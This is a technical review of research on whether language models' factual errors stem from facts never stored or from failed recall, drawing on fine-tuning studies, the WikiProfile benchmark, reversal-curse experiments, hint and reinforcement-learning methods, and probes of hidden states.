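An obvious remedy for missing facts is to add them by fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten prompts with both greedy decoding and sampling, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. By this test, 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

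They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did, it got worse at other questions. The researchers fitted a simple equation to its accuracy on a separate test, in percent:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer in fine-tuning, and u is the same share for unknown facts. The equation accounted for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. Stopping training early avoided most of the drop in accuracy, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

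The damage was greatest when all the training examples were unknown. On test facts the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy was 95.6 percent if training stopped early and 55.8 percent if it continued until the model had learned every example. These facts had been in the weights, so gaps in what pretraining had stored did not cause the new errors.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. In one test, they replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered only 56 to 59 percent of the test questions, but its accuracy on those questions stayed at 61.8 percent however long it trained.

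Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the main experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the fine-tuning used only known facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other studies that found more hallucinations after fine-tuning on unknown facts, including in longer answers.

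To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. A general habit of answering without a basis, or a lack of room, should have caused similar damage with both sets. The researchers concluded that new facts interfere with stored facts about things with similar names.

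This is strong evidence that a general habit was not the main cause in that experiment, but the experiment was not a demanding test of capacity. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such choices take fewer than 8 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's higher rate, a model of this size could hold 3 billion bits. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that the interference may make old facts harder to recall without erasing them.

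### Larger models, retrieval and rarity

If models lack rare facts because they have too little room to store them, larger models should answer more questions about them. Mallen and colleagues found little improvement. On their 4,000 least popular subjects, accuracy was 15 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16 percent for one with 20 billion and 19 percent for GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues found a steadier rise within the BLOOM family, where accuracy on rare facts increased in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size. But they calculated that, at that rate, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people. The same paper also gives a figure of 10^15 for competitive accuracy, so both figures are rough estimates.

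In Li's more recent tests of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, model size accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in accuracy on questions about facts ranging from common to very obscure. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. One would expect this pattern if models can learn skills more efficiently but have to store each arbitrary fact separately.

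However, Li removed questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which builds some of the link between model size and accuracy into the test. It is less clear that removing these questions would hide an improvement over time.

The view also predicts that retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, will help most with rare facts. This was true in both early studies. On the least popular subjects in PopQA, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a retrieved Wikipedia passage did better than GPT-3 without one. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse, because the passage could be misleading. Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph known to contain the answer, and the models then did best on the rarest facts.

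But failed recall would produce the same results, because a retrieved passage supplies the answer whether the model lacks the fact or fails to recall it, and a larger model may also be better at recall. Rare facts probably also appear in fewer wordings, so a model could learn to complete one of those sentences without being able to answer a question about the fact.

The deletion experiment has the same limitation. It shows that documents cause right answers when there are many of them, but when there were only a few, the model usually failed even though it had trained on them. Those few documents may have left nothing in the weights, or something that the question did not bring out. To find out, researchers have to check whether the model can complete the original text. Calderon and colleagues did this and concluded that recall is the main bottleneck.

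Gekhman and colleagues' repeated questioning also suggests that an ordinary test overstates how many facts a model lacks. Greedy decoding never produced the right answer for 53 percent of the facts, but sampling produced it at least once for about a third of those. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. The model more plausibly lacks the facts it never got right in 170 tries. Even after fine-tuning on other questions, it got at most 3.2 percent of those facts right.

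## The case that the model holds the fact but fails to retrieve it

To show that a wrong answer is a recall failure, researchers need evidence that the model has stored the fact and that an ordinary question fails to bring it out. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues published a benchmark that provides both. They concluded that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in it but often failed to recall them.

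### Testing storage and recall on the same fact

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Every fact links two things. A direct question asks for the one Wikipedia mentions second, and a reverse question asks for the one it mentions first. In Calderon and colleagues' example, Wikipedia mentions the band Oasis before the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig, so the direct question asks for the club.

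| Test | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the club's name | The Boardwalk |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about where Oasis first played | The Boardwalk |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only the question of where Oasis played its first show | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | Oasis |
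| Multiple choice, in four versions | One of the four direct and reverse questions, with four options | The Boardwalk or Oasis |

The completion test and the question in context measure encoding. Both give the model a passage, typically about 100 words long, that it probably saw in training. This should make a stored fact as easy as possible to produce. The researchers added the question in context because a chatbot may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact.

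A Gemini model wrote the questions and used Google Search to check for other possible answers. Many films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so the reverse question about that premiere also had to name the director, Paola Cortellesi. If any question about a fact failed these checks, the researchers dropped the fact.

A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are right, so it passes if five of its eight responses name the Boardwalk, two name other clubs and one is too vague to grade. By Calderon and colleagues' definitions, a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and it knows the fact if it passes all four questions that come without options. They measured encoding without thinking, since thinking might let a model work out the answer from other facts, and they measured knowledge both with and without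 it. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails both the encoding tests and the questions, even with thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Recall failure | Passes an encoding test but fails the questions, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Passes an encoding test but needs thinking to pass the questions | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
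| Direct recall | Passes an encoding test, and the questions without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 |
| Inference without encoding | Fails the encoding tests but passes the questions with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In the last profile, a model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

### How often recall fails

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Three of the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they could not recall 24 to 34 percent of all the facts even though they had encoded them. Thinking reduced this to 11 or 12 percent. Recall failures accounted for 87 percent of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro still failed on with thinking, and 72 percent of those that GPT-5.2 did. These models are about a year old, but the result fits Allen-Zhu and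 Li's estimate that a large model has room for everything in English Wikipedia.

One objection is that the passage may help a model work out a fact it hasn't stored. For example, a hundred words about a Manchester band narrow down the possible clubs. The researchers tried to exclude facts that were guessable from the passage, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed an encoding test on only 14 percent of the facts, so the passages can't have revealed many answers. A stronger model can infer more from the same passage, so its true rate of encoding may be somewhat lower than 98 percent. Even so, missing facts would explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures when it answers without thinking only if it had inferred nearly half of the facts that it completed but could not recall.

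The standard for knowing a fact is also strict, which raises the number of recall failures. A model fails if it can name the club when given the band but not the band when given the club. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65 percent. Someone who asked only where bands first played would therefore find about half as many recall failures as the profiles show.

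The researchers compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational ones and found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons. But when Wang and colleagues taught DeepSeek-R1 made-up facts, paraphrasing the question nearly quadrupled its errors. Perhaps the Wikipedia facts had appeared in many wordings during pretraining, while the made-up ones had not.

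### Rare facts and larger models

The early studies of rare facts could not determine whether models lacked these facts or failed to recall them. Calderon and colleagues measured the two separately, comparing facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones.

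Multiplying these rates shows that it directly recalled about 84 percent of popular facts and 60 percent of rare ones. About 20 points of that 24-point gap come from worse recall. The gap in recall was also larger than the gap in stored facts for nine of the other 12 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which often lacked the rare facts altogether. This helps reconcile the new results with the old ones, since the models in the early studies were also much weaker than GPT-5.

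The Gemma 3 family shows what happens as models get larger:

| Gemma 3 model | Encoding failures (% of facts) | Recall failures (% of facts) | Direct recall (% of encoded facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 6 |
| 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 24 |
| 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 37 |
| 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 47 |

The last column, calculated from Calderon and colleagues' results, suggests that larger models not only store more facts but also get better at recalling them. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from 6 to 47 percent with size, though even the largest Gemma model directly recalled less than half of what it had encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that a larger model does not necessarily get better at recalling what it stores, but a model that has encoded more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall.

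Newer models are not always better at direct recall. GPT-4.1 directly recalled 65.7 percent of all the facts, more than GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. When the newer models could think first, GPT-5 did better overall than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.2 was still slightly behind it.

A more serious limitation is that Wikipedia facts are unusually well covered. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and AI developers probably give it priority in training. WikiProfile also takes its facts from the opening paragraphs of articles, which other pages are especially likely to repeat. Even the rare facts in the benchmark are about subjects that have their own Wikipedia articles. The same models may well lack a fact that appears once on a local history page, such as the year the invented Ostrey bridge opened. Li's finding that larger models answer more questions about obscure facts gives some reason to expect this. Calderon and colleagues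 accept that their results may not hold for other kinds of text, so we can't assume the 98 percent figure applies to a test like AA-Omniscience.

### What thinking recovers

If thinking only gave a model more chances to guess, it should help about as much with facts the model lacks as with facts it has stored. It helped far more with stored facts. In the models trained to think, it recovered between 42 and 64 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only 4 to 19 percent of those they had not encoded. (These ranges come from the full table of results, because Calderon and colleagues give two slightly different ranges elsewhere.)

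These models also gave right answers more consistently when they could think, so the gain did not come from a wider spread of guesses. By contrast, the Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to think step by step, became more likely to get at least one of the eight responses right but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. In GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. How thinking helps models recall facts that require no reasoning is a separate question.

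### The reversal curse

Researchers knew about the difficulty with reverse questions before WikiProfile. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, which always put the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

When the description came first in training, GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, it supplied the description from the name 50 percent of the time and never supplied the name from the description. When given a description in this second case, it gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Training it on other facts in both orders, to show that such statements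 are reversible, did not help.

The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for their famous children, it got only 33 percent right, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. But models easily reversed a fact that was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic.

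Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the opposite order. They proposed training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

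Calderon and colleagues argue that failed reversals reflect failed recall rather than missing knowledge, because models do well on reverse questions when they can choose from four options. In this multiple-choice format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers reason that if the models had no link from the club back to the band, they should have struggled in this format too.

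But a model can also answer multiple-choice questions by elimination. One WikiProfile question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the wrong options, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, were both in Friends Again, so a model that has stored this can rule them out even if it has stored nothing about the right answer, Bobby Paterson. In the reverse version, one of the wrong options is Friends Again itself, which already appears in the question as the earlier band. High scores on multiple-choice questions therefore overstate how many facts a model has stored.

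Elimination is less of a problem with invented facts, because the model has no other information about the people. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, taught such facts to six small chatbots, then gave them the descriptions and asked for the names. When the name had come first in training, the chatbots got 0 to 4 percent right without options and 65 to 78 percent right with four options, where random guessing would get 25 percent. The training had left information in the weights that the chatbots failed to retrieve when they had no options to choose from.

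The same experiment suggests how the options helped. When Lin and colleagues told models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most began with a name from the options and recalled the description that went with it. A model can therefore answer a reverse question by recalling the description for each name and checking whether it fits. This strategy should fail on facts that training always presented with the description first, and the results showed that failure. On those facts, the chatbots supplied the name 85 to 94 percent of the time without options, but chose correctly only 22 to 31 percent of the time with options. One model wrote that *Abyssal Melodies* was by Xavier Pendleton, a wrong option, although it had learned that the composer was Hawthorne.

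Success on a reversed multiple-choice question is thus good evidence that the model has stored the fact in one direction, but much weaker evidence for a link in the other. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that the two directions need separate entries in the weights. They trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences, which can overcome the reversal curse. On invented celebrities, one such method brought BERT-Large to 86.4 percent on reversed facts, and another brought a Gemma model to 45 percent. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid, during training, the name that the reverse question would ask for.

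They also compared the models' internal activity when producing a fact in each direction. The two patterns of activity differed about as much as the patterns for separate facts, even in models that could answer in both directions. The models were small, and the comparison could have missed a more complicated connection between the patterns. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores a single fact and can retrieve it in either direction.

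Whether a model has failed to recall a fact or never learned it depends on what counts as one fact. Suppose a model can complete "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" but cannot name the band when given the venue. This is a recall failure if the sentence is a single fact, and missing knowledge if each direction is a separate fact. The first description is more useful for predicting what will help, because a model can sometimes reach the answer without learning anything new. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes models that learned to suggest candidate names while thinking and check each against what they had stored about it. Their accuracy on a single try stayed low, however, because a model has to suggest the right name before it can check it.

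### Supplying the first token

The start of the answer is a smaller hint than a list of options. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, began a model's response with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and counted only answers of two or more tokens, since otherwise the hint would be the whole answer.

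This one token corrected 22 to 49 percent of the errors, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46 percent of the errors but made 5.5 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. Merely starting the response did not help, since a random token lowered accuracy in every model. In the Llama 3.1 models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy.

One objection is that the first token gives information about the answer. As Sok and colleagues note, anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. They therefore paired questions with the same broad type of answer, such as a place or a person, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's, so every token was right for one question and wrong for the other. They used only questions for which the right token was not among the model's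 likely first tokens, and matched the probabilities of the two tokens to within a factor of about 2.7.

If the token worked only as a clue, the model should have continued both starts with equal confidence. All four models in this test were more confident after the right start in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If a model always favoured the right start when it had stored the answer and favoured either start equally often when it had not, it would have stored the answer in only 20 to 33 percent of these cases. Partial knowledge could also produce some of the effect, because a model that associates a question with France may be more confident after "P" than after "L" without having stored the host city.

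Sok and colleagues also checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a hint. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it got at least one right answer for 77 percent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. This suggests that the hint often brought out an answer the model could already produce. But one right answer in 16 could be luck, and it is a much looser standard than correctly completing the original passage.

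Supplying the first token isn't a practical fix for these errors, because someone has to know the answer already. The researchers tried letting Llama 3.1 8B choose among 36 possible first characters based on its own confidence. A right answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually assigned more confidence to its own wrong start.

### Rewarding right answers

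Training can improve recall without supplying the facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using reinforcement learning. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training, so the rewards could not have taught the models the answers.

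| Model | Natural Questions, before and after (% right) | SimpleQA, before and after (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 → 46.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 → 36.9 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4 → 34.1 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Natural Questions is a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Across all four collections in the study, the relative gain averaged about 27 percent. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also gained 15 points on Natural Questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers helped much less, as did taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model.

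To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original model. They then looked at the questions that this model got wrong under greedy decoding. When the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, the trained model got the question right about 52 percent of the time. When it had appeared in at least 65, the trained model was right about 84 percent of the time. So the training mostly turned answers that the model already gave occasionally into its first choice. With 256 tries per question, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones.

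The trained models got 6 to 13 percent of questions right even when the correct answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned model got at most 3.2 percent right on facts it had never produced in 170 tries. The two studies used different models and questions, but the higher figure suggests that even 128 failures do not prove that a fact is missing from the model.

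Part of the gain may have other explanations. The reward treats "I don't know" like a wrong answer, so a model that used to abstain would learn to guess, and some guesses would be right. A single success in 256 tries can also be luck, especially when there are few plausible answers. Neither explains well the steady link between how often the model gave an answer before training and how often training made it the model's top answer.

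SimpleQA is the exception, since none of the three models improved meaningfully on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models were right too rarely to receive enough rewards. It is at least as likely that models of this size never stored most of SimpleQA's obscure facts, which would leave few for the training to help them recall.

### Answers lost to format

Some facts that a model seems to have forgotten still show up in its multiple-choice answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. Its score fell from 65 to 44 percent. They also turned a subset of the trivia questions into multiple choice. On that subset, the open-ended score fell by a similar amount, but the multiple-choice score barely changed.

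The researchers then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly after it. In 77.3 percent of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the response. The study counted a TriviaQA answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer, but the medical training had paired each answer with an explanation. The model could therefore get no credit for a response that gave the right name and then explained it.

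When Chen and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the model got 90 percent of the 300 questions right again. Even if the examples fixed every formatting error, they must also have recovered at least 38 of the other 68 answers. Some of those had been wrong names, so the training had also caused some real errors, and the examples could not fix them all.

In most of these cases, the model recalled the fact but the scoring rejected the way it was expressed. A grader that looks for the right answer anywhere in the response, like the one for SimpleQA, would have accepted many of them. The study therefore shows that a lower score may not mean the model has forgotten the fact, but it adds little to the evidence from WikiProfile, where a language model graded the responses by their meaning. Format also can't explain Kaplan and colleagues' results with invented places, because the damage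 there depended on the places' names and not on the kind of answer.

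## Signs of unspoken knowledge inside the network

WikiProfile and the experiments with hints use what a model writes to infer what it has stored. Other researchers study the numbers a network computes before it writes anything. Some report that these numbers indicate right answers that the model almost never gives.

### How a probe works

A language model usually passes text through a few dozen layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, each hidden state has 2,304 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true.

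To build one, they collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chile". They run the model on each statement and record the hidden state h at one layer and one token. Then they fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that this formula gives high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

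The term w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. If h contained only the numbers 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and b = −0.2, then w · h + b would be 0.5 and the probability 0.62. Researchers call this kind of probe linear. It only adds up weighted numbers, so it can do little computation beyond that. The language model does not change.

The last step is to test the probe on a topic it wasn't trained on, such as animals. A probe that had only learned which countries appear in the true statements would fail this test. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

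Many studies used artificial statements like the ones about Lima. Servedio (2025) objected that these are unrealistic, so a probe that works on them may not work on text the model generates.

### Signals at the answer itself

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on models' own answers. They used two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews.

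They found that a probe's accuracy depends on which token it reads. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", whether the answer is right depends only on the tokens of "Hartford". On TriviaQA, the probe for the chat version of Mistral reached an AUC of 0.85 at the end of the exact answer and 0.71 at the end of the response, while the best method based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.75. For the chat version of Llama 3, the same three scores were closer together, at 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79.

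A probe on Mistral already reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how well the model handles a question rather than a check on its answer.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes can also tell apart answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral and chose the one that the probe scored highest. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. On those questions, the probe often used the hidden states to pick out an answer that the model rarely gave. Such groups make the method look especially good, however, because always choosing the most common answer is bound to fail on them. The probe added little where the model was already mostly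 right.

The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, it usually scored above 0.5 but rarely beat the model's output probabilities. Probes transferred better between datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of truth rather than one universal signal.

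### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A probe that flags a wrong answer may only be picking up uncertainty, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank right answers to a question above plausible wrong ones:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

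K depends on how the answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, which rely only on output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of judging the answer correct when asked. Their internal score came from a linear probe. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if its average K is statistically significantly higher with the internal score than with every external score.

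One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers. Two are right and four are wrong, so there are eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one.

| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
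| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, while the model itself would usually have answered "BMW". K measures only the order of the answers. Even the top answer got a probe score below 0.5, so a probe used to accept or reject single answers would have rejected all six.

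The full study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 questions for each on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1 and had another language model grade them. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent (for example, a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5), ranging from 14 percent in Llama to 57 percent in Gemma.

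For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Whenever the model had not generated the right answer, the researchers added it to the list of candidates. The probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one in 9 percent of all questions. A stricter count included only cases where the model had produced no wording of the right answer and gave the added one a probability below 1 percent. These made up 7.2 percent of all questions, or about one in eight of those with 1,000 wrong answers. Luck is an unlikely explanation if there were many candidates, since a random ranking would put the right answer above 50 wrong ones only once in 51 tries.

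Gekhman and colleagues removed the probe's training questions that overlapped with the test, so it could not have learned the test answers from them. They also trained it on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. If the right answers had come from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe might have learned to recognise hard questions rather than wrong answers.

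The probe could still have learned a shortcut, preferring answers that are likely or neatly worded. The right answers in its training data were the model's greedy answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which produces much stranger text. Likelihood can't explain the main result, because the probe beat the model's own probabilities. But neat wording could have inflated the 9 percent, since the added answers came straight from the dataset. Adding wrong names from the same dataset would show by how much.

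The hidden knowledge was also hard to use. Greedy decoding got 21.2 percent of the questions right, choosing the most probable sample got 22.3 percent, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest got 23.7 percent. The probe would have reached 32 percent if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but it can only choose an answer the model has generated. The compute needed for sampling limited the study to small models, so it did not estimate the gap in today's largest ones.

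### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate missing knowledge from failed recall by repeating questions, without the passages that WikiProfile uses. They asked Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each question six times after three worked examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right, and an error as ignorance if none was. They left out questions with one to five right answers.

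They then tried to make the models fail on the known facts by changing the prompt in four ways:

| Change to the prompt | Known facts answered wrongly, TriviaQA (%) | Known facts answered wrongly, Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be entirely factual and precise | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| A request for help written in the style of an invented person | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| A story with typing errors, in which a weak student needs only half marks | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
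| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

The ranges cover the three models. Wrong examples predictably led to wrong answers, but even a request for accuracy caused errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be factual. Some of the other errors may be due to format, because the test allowed only five tokens and required an exact match.

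Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1 to 3 percent of the errors from ignorance. Part of that difference comes from how they sorted the questions. They had already shown that the models could state the known facts under another prompt, and they had chosen the other questions because six attempts all failed.

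As the WikiProfile results suggest, the "ignorance" group probably also contains many facts the models had stored. The study is therefore good evidence that models get known facts wrong, but it can't show how many errors come from missing knowledge.

A linear classifier used the network's hidden states to sort cases into right answers, errors on known facts and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy was 60 to 70 percent when the prompt contained wrong examples and about 50 percent with the other prompts. Guessing would give 33 percent.

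### How the network assembles a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how a model gets from a name to a fact about it. One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". The paper studies two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each, all of which that model completed correctly.

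Each layer of these networks has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Geva and colleagues switched off one part at a time and measured what changed. They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add information about the subject to the hidden state of the last token in its name. In GPT-2, the hidden state for "Iron Man" came to favour words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early feed-forward networks in a row removed about 88 percent of these related words.
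2. Attention carries the relation, here "is owned by", to the final token of the prompt. Blocking this path lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent.
3. In later layers, attention picks the requested attribute out of the subject's hidden state and copies it to the final token. Blocking the path from the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 percent.

In the third step, attention has to select the answer from many candidates. When attention extracted the answer, it ranked on average about 1,000th in the list of words derived from the subject's hidden state. But this account is incomplete, because the researchers saw attention extract the answer in only 68 percent of GPT-2's correct predictions.

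Geva and colleagues left out wrong answers, so they could not say where recall goes wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". In their example of an unassociated error, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. An associated error would be saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name.

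In unassociated errors, recall went wrong at the first step. The subject's hidden state was weaker than for right answers, and little information about the subject reached the final token. These errors made up 84 percent of Llama's errors and were most common for obscure subjects. In associated errors, all three steps looked much as they did for right answers, but the network produced the wrong attribute. The similarity in attention is partly a result of how Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors, but they also found similarities when they tested the other two steps.

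Neither pattern fully separates missing knowledge from failed recall. A weak start could mean that the weights contain little about Brenda Johnston, or that her name did not activate what they do contain. In an associated error, the weights may not contain the right city, or a stronger association may have overridden it.

### What a probe may be reading instead

Cheang and colleagues also tested probes on their two groups of errors. In Llama, a probe at the final token separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. The figures for Mistral were 0.92 and 0.63. They concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the result is true. That would explain why probes seem to work well on a mixed set of errors, most of which are unassociated. It also makes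 probes least useful for errors about famous people and places.

This objection is weaker against *Inside-Out* because the candidate answers to each question all concerned the same subject. A general signal that the model recognises Volvo would not rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". However, the probe might rank candidates by how strongly each is associated with the subject, which could produce the right order without any separate signal for truth.

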